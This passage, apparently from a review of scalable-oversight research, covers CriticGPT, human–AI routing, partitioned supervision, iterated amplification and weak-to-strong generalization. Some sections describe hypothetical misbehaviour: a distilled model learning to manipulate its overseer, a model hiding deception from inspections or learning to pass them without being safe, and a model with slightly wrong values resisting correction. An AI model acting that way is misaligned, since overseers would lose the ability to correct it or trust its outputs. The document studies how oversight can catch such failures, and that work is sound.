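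CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, much more often than people did. In another test, reviewers started with its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews by unaided people. The reviewers therefore helped mostly by removing false alarms.

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. CriticGPT's search procedure can adjust this trade-off. It generates 28 candidate critiques and scores each by adding a bonus for every piece of code criticized to the critique's reward-model score, then chooses the one with the highest total. Raising the bonus produces longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training a model, because finding out would require a separate round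 of data collection and training for each setting.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped people, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. But choosing which answers to recheck is also useful, and most of these tasks didn't involve code, even though CriticGPT had been trained to review code.

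McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the corrected ratings would write better answers. They note that it might not, because a critic can add consistent mistakes of its own to the ratings.

### Do laboratories use these methods?

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

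The CriticGPT trial is nearly a counterexample. It used real ChatGPT training data and reviewers from the pool OpenAI paid to produce such data. But McAleese and colleagues present it as an experiment, and finding errors in a training set is different from routinely using a critic to build one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that human raters may always defer to a persuasive explanation. It still recommends showing them AI critiques, but that doesn't establish that the company does so.

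Laboratories use AI to check AI. *Comprehension Audits* cites the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, who described a development process in which reviews are automatic and people step in only for exceptions. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to ask another copy of the Astra model to read the first copy's output. In these cases, AI replaces most of the human reading instead of helping a person reach a verdict.

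The claim is therefore plausible if an oversight protocol has to end in a human judgement, but harder to defend if review by AI alone also counts. It covers only the methods that laboratories have documented, and they may use others.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

People can also add more by focusing on the tasks where the AI is weakest. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested this with 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' replies. An AI rater and a group of 475 people each judged whether the sentences were accurate.

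The AI rater split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict became its confidence. If all 50 attempts were usable and 31 gave that verdict, its confidence would be 0.62.

Overall, the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and a majority vote of people on 80.6%. People did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The table gives the percentage each got right, with the second row calculated from the totals:

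| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5 | 71.3 |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92 | 82 |

Using people's verdicts for the first row and the AI's for the second gave an accuracy of 89.3%. People were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the 280 of 1,918 sentences sent to them, which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points (280/1,918 × 10.8). The researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

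Sending people only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence left about 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes unchecked, which is more than half. This method can't catch a mistake that the AI makes confidently every time.

### Evidence without a verdict

The AI got about 40% of the 280 uncertain sentences wrong, but it might still help people with them. The DeepMind researchers gave nine groups of raters different parts of its output and a tenth group none.

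Of the kinds of help tested, only the AI's search results and selected quotations, shown without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved raters' accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

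Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Another group saw two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate. The write-ups neither helped nor misled them, possibly because there was so much text that the raters ignored it.

An AI can find the right source and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a sentence says a bridge opened in 1932. The AI finds a page that confirms the date, but misreads it and marks the sentence inaccurate. A person who sees only the page can easily judge the sentence correctly, while someone who also sees the AI's verdict has to notice that the page contradicts it.

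This also means the test favoured evidence over verdicts. The researchers divided the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, not by whether its quotations were misleading, and they acknowledge this limitation. A harder test would use only cases where the AI had selected misleading quotations.

The team collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence. A majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% across all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences. Showing these more practised raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

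Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, also compared evidence with explanations. They showed 162 members of the public 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one article described a study in Scotland, and the wrong answer placed it in Alberta, Canada. To check the answers, each person had either the whole article, the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, or an AI-written explanation. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it:

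| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Accuracy (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Answers accepted (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
| Wrong answers caught (%) | 74 | 81 | 40 |

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the explanations made their readers much worse at detecting errors. These readers accepted nearly every right answer and about 60% of the wrong ones. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did, though they trusted the explanations no more than the others trusted the article or the passages.

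Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to write explanations justifying each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The model sometimes pointed out an error anyway. A critic instructed to look for faults would probably have done better, so the result is mainly a warning about explanations written to justify an answer. People who saw passages, however, rejected more of the right answers. For answers that combined several pieces of information, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations.

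### When nobody knows which source to trust

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a larger follow-up led by one of the DeepMind researchers, did not reproduce the success of routing. It used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, including some about whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three unaided people, drawn from 416 raters, were right on 62.5% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model.

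People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so a router that always chose correctly between them would reach 78.0% accuracy. But no method the researchers tried came close. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

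Part of the problem was that the models' confidence was an unreliable guide to whether they were right. If one right answer and one wrong answer from Sonnet are picked at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Agreement among human raters was less reliable, at 64%. A router has to compare these two signals to choose between the AI's answer and the humans', and each correct AI answer it overrules cancels out a correction elsewhere.

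Assistance made people's answers more like the AI's. In one method, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. With this help, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions Sonnet had got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on questions it had got right. A second method divided each task into smaller questions, many of which Gemini had already answered. Accuracy on the questions Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Unaided groups recognized 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, while groups using the two methods recognized 81.2% and 84.9%.

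The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the changes. But the results fit the earlier fact-checking results, because both methods gave people proposed answers as well as evidence. A laboratory that combined assisted judgements with the AI's own would often count the same mistake twice.

### Ruling out one answer

The methods described so far need someone to judge whether an answer is right. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) instead ask specialists to rule out wrong answers in their own fields. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be certain that the problem isn't heart disease. If each possible answer belongs to a different field, specialists can help measure a model's accuracy even when none of them could answer the whole question.

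Suppose every question has K possible answers and there is one specialist for each answer. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the right answer is the one in their field. A yes gives the researchers the full answer, and a no rules out one option. With four options and reliable specialists, about a quarter of the questions will get a yes.

Let A be the model's accuracy and r the share of its answers that match the ruled-out option, among questions where the specialist said no. A right answer can't match, because specialists rule out only wrong options. The model is wrong with probability 1 − A, and its answer is then one of K − 1 wrong options. The specialist was equally likely to rule out any of these, so the two match with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore:

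r = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1)r

If there are four options and the model chooses the ruled-out one 5% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. This holds whichever wrong options the model chooses most often, because choosing the specialist at random gives each wrong option the same chance of being ruled out.

A match also shows that a particular answer is wrong, but most wrong answers won't produce a match. In this example, the model gets 15 of every 100 questions wrong, and the specialists expose five of those errors. The method is therefore better for measuring a model's overall accuracy than for deciding whether to accept a single answer.

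### The cost of partial answers

A ruled-out option carries less information than a full answer. With n ruled-out options, the variance of the estimate is:

(K − 1)²r(1 − r)/n = (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n

With n full answers, the variance of the accuracy estimate is A(1 − A)/n, where A is the model's accuracy. Dividing the variance for n ruled-out options by this shows that matching the precision of full answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many ruled-out options, where K is the number of options per question. For a model that is 85% accurate on four-option questions, the ratio is about 3.4. With 400 of each, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points using ruled-out options and 1.8 using full answers. The ratio rises sharply when there are many options and the model is often wrong, reaching 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

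Yin and colleagues reduce the error by combining the estimates from both kinds of answer, giving more weight to the more precise one. If four specialists divide 1,000 questions at random, they should produce about 250 full answers and 750 ruled-out options. For the model that is 85% accurate, the standard error is about 2.3 points using only the full answers, 2.4 using only the ruled-out options, and 1.6 using both.

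The specialists must be chosen at random, or the estimate can be far off. Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly and otherwise always picks the same kind of tempting wrong answer. The other two wrong options are obviously wrong. With random specialists, the model picks the ruled-out option 13.3% of the time, and the formula correctly gives 60%. If the specialists rule out only obviously wrong options, the model never picks a ruled-out option, and the formula gives 100%. If they always rule out the tempting one, the model picks it 40% of the time, and the formula gives −20%.

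Random selection prevents this only if the chosen specialist always answers. If specialists skip cases they are unsure about, they will probably leave the tempting options in place more often, which makes the model look better than it is.

Specialists can also be wrong. Suppose they reject the right answer in their own field 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The estimate for the 85% model then falls to about 77%, because specialists wrongly rule out some of its right answers. Mistakes can also push the estimate up. If the same misleading symptoms fool both the model and a cardiologist into diagnosing heart disease, the cardiologist will say yes and the model's wrong answer will count as right. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for biased and uncertain labels, but leave adding them to later work.

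### Tests without specialists

Yin and colleagues ran their experiments without specialists, using existing answer keys to generate the responses that perfect specialists would give. These responses automatically satisfied the uniformity assumption, so the experiments tested how the estimates behave with limited data, not whether real specialists can supply reliable labels.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 78.0% on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, when graded with the full answer key. Estimates from three samples of 300 ruled-out options averaged 77.0%, but had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Estimates that combined 300 full answers with a larger number of ruled-out options averaged 78.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

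The estimates were much less stable when the task was to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On the original set of 496 reports, the model's estimated accuracy was 10.8% based on ruled-out options and 19.4% based on the sample of full answers. On an extended set of 3,269 reports, the estimate from ruled-out options was the higher one, at 26.6% compared with 21.7% from full answers.

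Yin and colleagues also used ruled-out options to improve AI systems. They ran two programs that search for better ways to combine calls to a language model, and scored each design without the full answer key. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and classifying medical abstracts. But the researchers tried two scores, the share of answers that avoided the ruled-out option and the accuracy calculated from that share, and reported whichever produced the better system. The second score always rises with the first, so both rank any set of designs in the same order, and some of the difference between runs using different scores may have been luck.

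Many real tasks don't come with a list of possible answers, let alone a specialist for each. Yin and colleagues suggest that software debugging could meet both conditions, with the engineer responsible for each component saying whether the fault lies there. But some faults arise only from how two components interact. Every engineer could then correctly report that their own component works as designed, and the right answer would not be on the list.

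## Training a model to imitate a person working with copies of it

Most of the methods described so far require a person to spend time checking every answer. Training a model can take millions of answers, and some tasks, such as comparing two plans for a city's public transport, are too large for one person to judge well even once. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to turn a person's work on small questions into training data for large ones.

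### The loop

Call the person H and the model in training X. One round goes as follows:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a smaller one that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. H reads the reply and asks another, up to a fixed number of times.
3. H combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts X to predict that answer from the original question alone.
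5. The improved X replaces the old copies, and H moves on to harder questions.

In the first three steps, H and the copies form a system that Christiano and colleagues call Amplifyᴴ(X). These steps are the amplification, and the fourth is the distillation.

Amplifyᴴ(X) can do better than X alone because X has to answer a large question in one go, while H can give each copy a manageable part. To compare two transport plans, H might ask copies of X to estimate construction costs, look for risks, and work out which passengers each plan would serve badly. The arrangement can be useful even if it is very inefficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from their better answers.

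H also supplies the goal. Transport plans have no answer key, so H has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh benefits against costs. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these value judgements along with the skill, because both affect the answers it imitates.

### Three rounds of a small example

Suppose 64 houses pass parcels around. Each house always sends its parcels to one particular house, named on a card there. H has to say where a parcel from house 7 will be after a given number of moves. H asks one copy of X about the first half of the moves and another about the second half, then reads a card if one move is left over.

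| Round | Moves X can already work out | Moves H can work out with X | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2–3 | For 2 moves, H reads two cards. |
| 2 | 2–3 | 4–7 | For 5 moves, one copy works out 2, another works out the next 2, and H reads a card. |
| 3 | 2–7 | 8–15 | For 11 moves, one copy works out 5, another works out the next 5, and H reads a card. |

In round 1, X answers at random, so it can't help H and learns only what H can do alone. After the third round, X can directly name the house reached after 11 moves. Two more rounds extend this to 63 moves. H never takes more than three steps, whereas someone who split a 63-move question into single moves would have to read 63 cards.

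If training goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of H would produce. But X learns only to predict the answer, so it may use a completely different method. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

### The 2018 experiments

The parcel puzzle is an everyday version of one of the five tasks in the 2018 experiments. The last column gives the number of times the researchers consulted H during training:

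| Task | How H splits it | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an item through up to 63 repeats of a rearrangement | Halve the number of repeats | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by two others | Find those two values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Find the label that a group of connected points shares | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
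| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the route, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up all values that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

A hand-written program played H in place of a person, and the researchers trained a model, H′, to predict the program's decisions. H′ learned which subquestion to ask next and how to combine the replies, then stood in for H to produce the answers that X imitated. This kept the number of consultations with the program low, because learning to split a question is easier than learning to answer it.

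For comparison, the researchers trained a model directly on the true answers, which took tens of millions of examples. X learned all five tasks with at most modestly more training steps than that model, though it used about twice as much computation per question. X had no answer key for whole questions, but H always received correct replies to the simplest ones, such as what is written on a single card.

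Sometimes H only needed a method that improved on X's suggestions. In the network task, the program got two suggestions for the first point on the route. It discarded any that the starting point didn't connect to, and if both were valid, it compared distances to choose between them. This produced a slightly better suggestion to use as training data, and X's suggestions improved over many repetitions.

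These results show that the loop can be stable and need only a manageable amount of computation when the splits are exact. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate the messy way people would do it. The program used as H, unlike a person, couldn't get tired, misread a reply or believe a persuasive mistake. The researchers also chose question sets that already included the subquestions H would ask. For a real task, developers would have to predict what people will ask and make sure that X trains on those questions.

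### Imitating the answer, imitating the process, or earning a score

In the 2018 experiments, X learned from questions and final answers, while H′ learned from transcripts of the whole process. A developer could also train X on the transcripts, so that it writes out subquestions and replies that an overseer could read. But as the arithmetic examples showed, this written record may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Training X on answers alone makes it faster but leaves no written steps to inspect.

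Developers could also have Amplifyᴴ(X) score X's answers and train X to get high scores. X could then produce a transport plan that neither H nor the copies would have thought of, as long as they could recognize it as good. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to need some version of this training.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) compares imitation with scoring. He defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a person answering questions with access to M. With unlimited data, model size and training time, M would eventually match a system that Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of other people, each of whom can consult more people, and so on indefinitely.

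Hubinger argues for imitation because this limit contains only people, so developers can reason about how it would behave from who the people are and what instructions they follow. If M instead learns to win approval, the limit is a tree in which people alternate with models that try to maximize approval. That tree's behavior is much harder to predict, because a model can win approval with an answer that is convincing but wrong. The person can avoid this by writing an answer before seeing M's, then scoring M on how close it came. M then gains nothing by being persuasive, but the score is again a form of imitation, so M gets no credit for a better idea than the person had.

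Hubinger's argument is about a limit that no real model will reach. A trained model will be an imperfect copy, and most of the dispute about iterated amplification is over the effects of those imperfections. The method works only if splitting questions keeps helping, distillation loses little, errors don't build up over the rounds, and the trained model keeps the overseer's aims.

### Whether splitting keeps helping

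The film review experiment and Ought's programming relay suggested that people may be unable to split many real problems into parts. Even if they can, the gains from training might stop at some point. In a critique that MIRI published with Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky describes a Go program that plays somewhat better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Training another program to reproduce the results of longer runs would not get past that point, because nothing in the process shows which moves win games.

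Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He doesn't think this is a serious limit, because he expects people's answers to become good enough eventually, even if each person works for only a short time. Hubinger is less sure, and notes that a tree of people may be unable to reproduce a flash of insight. Nobody has measured how far real people's answers would keep improving. The 2018 tasks can't show this, because each could be split by a method already known to work.

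### What a copy loses

Distillation has to reproduce a person's work closely enough to keep what made it trustworthy. Yudkowsky argues that this is hard because exact imitation often takes more ability than doing the task well. A program that played Go so much like the historical master Shūsaku that a scholar couldn't tell them apart would be harder to build than one that could beat him. An AI that could copy people exactly would therefore already be extremely powerful, and developers would need some other way to make it safe.

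A less exact copy might differ from the original in ways nobody notices. In Yudkowsky's example, a copy is asked for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and writes one that also makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. Testing whether the program solves the cube won't reveal the signals. Yudkowsky wouldn't expect such a program from a copy that was just a slightly less intelligent version of a trustworthy person. But people can't rule it out if all they know is that they can't tell the copy from a person.

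Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't plausible and doesn't rely on it. He wants copies whose imperfections make them less capable without giving them harmful aims. He would have a smarter system that can see some of a copy's internal workings check the copy's actions for harmful side effects. Developers would also search for situations in which the copy is likely to behave badly. He considers both problems hard, and says he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either was impossible. The case for amplification therefore depends on two other methods, neither of which existed when he wrote.

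### How errors grow from round to round

In the parcel example, H needs two correct replies to give one correct answer. Suppose H makes no mistakes, but distillation spoils 1% of the answers that would have been right. X is then right 99% of the time after round 1. In round 2, both replies must be right and X must learn the result correctly, so its accuracy is 0.99² × 0.99, or 97.0%. After n rounds it is:

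0.99^(2ⁿ − 1)

The table shows X's accuracy in percent. In the last column, H puts each subquestion to three copies and accepts the majority's answer, assuming that the copies make mistakes independently:

| Round | 1% lost | 0.1% lost | 1% lost, three independent copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| 2 | 97.0 | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| 3 | 93.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| 5 | 73.2 | 96.9 | 98.9 |
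| 10 | 0.003 | 35.9 | 98.9 |

A barely noticeable loss in each round destroys the model's accuracy within ten rounds. Christiano and colleagues observed a mild form of this. Amplifyᴴ′(X), which uses H′ in place of H, was slightly less accurate on each level of questions than X was on the level below, and X was always less accurate than the system it imitated. The losses stayed manageable partly because X kept training on easy questions while it learned harder ones. The researchers increased the size of the puzzles only when X could predict at least 85% of its training answers. Reducing the loss in each round to 0.1% is enough to keep accuracy at 97% after five rounds, as the table shows.

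The large calculated gain from voting assumes that the copies make mistakes independently, but copies of one model don't. If all three always gave the same wrong answer, accuracy after five rounds would be back at 73%. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, raises this concern about using AI agents for safety research, because shared weights, data and training may make their outputs more alike than people's. H could get a more independent check by splitting the question differently, for instance by asking about six moves and then five instead of five, five and one. That helps only if the copies don't make the same mistake with both splits.

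The example also treats errors as random. Christiano's own list of possible fatal obstacles, *Prize for probable problems*, includes errors that amplification makes worse and that are hard to control. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes how such an error could arise. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. The next model learns to produce acceptable plans quickly, and after a few more rounds it may be very good at manipulating H. H would then be relying on the same copies to find out what had gone wrong.

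### Keeping the overseer's aims

Even if every person means well, the whole system may not do what they want. Yudkowsky compares the people to clerks who each carry out a tiny part of a computation. If the computation involves mathematics that none of them understands, they can't tell whether their work does good or harm, and their good intentions don't affect the result. This could happen in iterated amplification because each person works only briefly and sees little of the problem.

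Christiano replies that he isn't claiming a system of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. He thinks harmful aims come from particular kinds of optimization, such as a search for whatever wins approval. He would therefore start with weak agents that don't perform these kinds of optimization, combine them in ways that don't introduce any, and repeat. He and Yudkowsky agree that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together without understanding it. Christiano thinks their underlying disagreement is about whether people can divide up thinking, and he hopes to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

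*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* also objects that a model's good behaviour always depends on what it can do. A spam filter is harmless as long as it can only sort messages. Each new model takes on harder tasks and has more options than the last, so evidence that the old model behaved well doesn't prove that the new one will. An agent that handles only part of a task may also lack the context to judge side effects. For example, a driver told to get someone to a meeting can't know whether a detour is worth it without knowing how important the meeting is.

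According to a comment below that essay, Christiano's answer is that the models need to be corrigible, meaning that they try to help the user and keep the user in control. They don't need a complete set of human values. A model that is slightly wrong about how to be helpful should still accept correction, whereas one with slightly wrong values might have a reason to resist it. The commenter adds that this tolerance for error "may well be a mirage", and that learning to be corrigible could be as difficult as learning values.

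Because imitation may not preserve the overseer's aims, Hubinger adds regular inspections in which Amp(M), the person working with copies of M, examines M's internal workings for signs of deception. Amp(M) is also the system M learned to imitate, so it would be at least as capable as M if M had only matched it. But M may have found a more efficient method and become more capable than Amp(M), and hiding deception may be easier than finding it. Developers could instead make passing the inspection a goal throughout M's training, which might stop deception from developing but might also teach M to satisfy the inspector without being safe.

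### Loops with language models

The best evidence that repeated amplification and distillation can produce large gains comes from Go. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero searched through possible moves to improve on its first choice, then trained on the results to make better first choices. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero with search surpassed the version that had trained for months and beaten the world-class player Lee Sedol. The paper gives the number of training rounds as 1,960, but 4.9 million games at 25,000 per round make 196. It suggests that language models could improve in the same way. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so AlphaGo Zero didn't need a person to define success.

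The company Deep Cogito trains language models with a loop that it calls iterated distillation and amplification, the name often used for Christiano's method. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes an amplification step that gives the model more computation through techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses. The company then trains the model to produce the improved results directly. It reported that its model with 70 billion parameters outperformed Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size. The two models differ in more than the loop, so the comparison doesn't show how much the loop contributed.

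Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to models with up to 671 billion parameters. The largest model was trained with feedback on its reasoning as well as its final output, which brings it closer to imitating the process. Its chains of reasoning were 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek R1, a model whose performance it roughly matched, according to the company.

Neither post describes a person who splits questions or combines the model's replies, the way H does in the 2018 proposal. People did contribute something, since Deep Cogito's stated costs include human data. The company presents not depending on an overseer as a strength, because the overseer's intelligence no longer limits the model. It also calls the method an alignment strategy, which is harder to justify. In Christiano's version, the person's choices determine what counts as a good answer. Without a person,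 that depends on whatever selects the better response, and the posts don't explain how the selection works on questions that no program can check.

*SAGE-32B* (2026) uses the phrase "Distillation and Amplification" for yet another method. A smaller model learns from about five million records of a larger DeepSeek model attempting computer tasks. The smaller model also learns to correct its own failed answers using a teacher's critique. Because the help comes from a stronger model instead of copies of the student, this method shows how to pass on existing ability but not how to go beyond it.

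*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes a training loop in which people take part only as users. They generate text with a released model and keep what meets their needs, and developers train the next model on what they keep. The paper reports that repeating this process substantially improved models' planning, but warns that the users' choices act as a hidden reward that developers may struggle to control. Unlike H, these users pick finished answers without having worked through the parts, so a later model could learn to produce whatever they tend to accept.

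## What a stronger model learns from weaker supervisors

Iterated amplification needs people who can judge the parts of a large task, but a program did that work in the 2018 experiments. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used people instead, training OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize whole novels with feedback from labellers who hadn't read them. A model trained this way could become better than the people who supervised it, or it could repeat their mistakes.

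### Summarizing a book in pieces

GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so a simple program cut each book into passages and the model summarized each one. The program then joined the summaries and the model summarized the result, and these steps were repeated until one summary was left. Each round cut the text to roughly a tenth to a fifth of its length. At a tenth per round, a 100,000-word novel would shrink to 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100. The model also received its summaries of earlier passages to help it follow the story.

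Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers used these comparisons to train it further by RLHF. Comparing summaries was about three times as fast as writing them. In a test on single passages, training on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons produced a better model than training on 20,000 written summaries. If the researchers hadn't split the books, someone would have had to read a whole book for each piece of training data, which would have cost more than 50 times as much.

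Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of the model's own summaries, so labellers couldn't see mistakes made at lower levels. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and described a marriage proposal. A labeller at the next level would have had no reason to object to a summary that repeated the mistake.

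For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that some human summaries also received. But on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the model's summaries of individual parts, because they contained the errors from every level.

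The model could therefore do a job that none of its supervisors had done during training, but not as well as they could after reading the book. The labellers could read well enough but lacked the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervisors who couldn't do the task at all.

The model needed less supervision than expected. One version received feedback only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that combined them. It did about as well on whole books as a version with feedback at every level. This may have worked because summarizing summaries is similar to summarizing passages. Training at the higher levels was difficult, and the last model trained on whole books was noticeably worse than the one before it.

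### Copying one person's questions

Recchia and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from much less human work, a single conversation. Participants in their first study had scored below the model they questioned, but some were better at questioning it than others. To decide who earned a £6 bonus, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 one of a participant's conversations and told it to imitate that person's strategy on a new question about the same subject. GPT-3.5 then wrote both the questions and the replies in a new conversation and gave a preferred answer.

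They did this with 72 new questions for each of the 192 participants. GPT-3.5 alone scored 75% on these questions, and participants would earn the bonus if imitating them raised its score by at least 10 points. Nobody's strategy raised it that much, although the best reached 84.9%.

The best of the 192 scores was probably partly due to luck. If imitation had no effect and each answer had an independent 75% chance of being right, about six participants would reach 61 correct answers out of 72, or 84.7%. The real scores probably varied less by chance, because GPT-3.5 answered the same questions each time. The best participant also had unusually long conversations, which Recchia and colleagues think led the model to reconsider its first answer, much as step-by-step reasoning does. If so, GPT-3.5 benefited from extra reasoning and didn't necessarily learn a better way to catch errors.

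This was a test of prompting, because the model's parameters never changed. GPT-3.5 had the conversation in its input as an example, and would have gone back to its usual behavior without that example. To test training, researchers would adjust the model's parameters using many conversations and then give it new questions with no example. The missed target doesn't show that training would fail, because a model trained on hundreds of conversations might learn a pattern that no single one reveals. Training could also teach the model people's mistakes, since each conversation ended with the participant's answer, right or wrong.

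### Measuring what a student gains

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of a human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers and treated its score as the ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student scores higher than its supervisor.

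Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, provide figures for an example. A model with 1 billion parameters answered 43.1% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. A 13-billion model trained on its answers scored 74.7%, and one trained on the correct answers scored 81.2%:

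PGR = (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 0.83

The 13-billion-parameter model had already scored 73.8% before any of this training, so leaving it alone would have given a PGR of 0.81. Training on the weak labels added only 0.9 of the 7.4 points available, or 12%, which is the figure Uzunoğlu and colleagues use. A high PGR can therefore mean that the student could already do the task and learned almost nothing from its supervisor.

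Burns and colleagues expect a weak supervisor to bring out what a strong model already knows, not to teach it new skills. But if prompting alone can bring out that knowledge, the supervisor isn't needed. On many of their language tasks, giving the largest models five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as training them.

Their results varied widely by task:

| Task | Typical PGR after training on weak labels |
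|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About 0.5 for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, which was a surprise in 2023. But they recovered least on the last task, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on models more capable than people.

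### Which mistakes the student copies

With unlimited data, a student trained to reproduce its supervisor's labels should eventually copy them perfectly, for a PGR of 0. It can do better only because training stops before then. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw its accuracy rise and then fall, even before it had seen all the training data once. The student was overfitting to the weak labels and had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes as well as the task.

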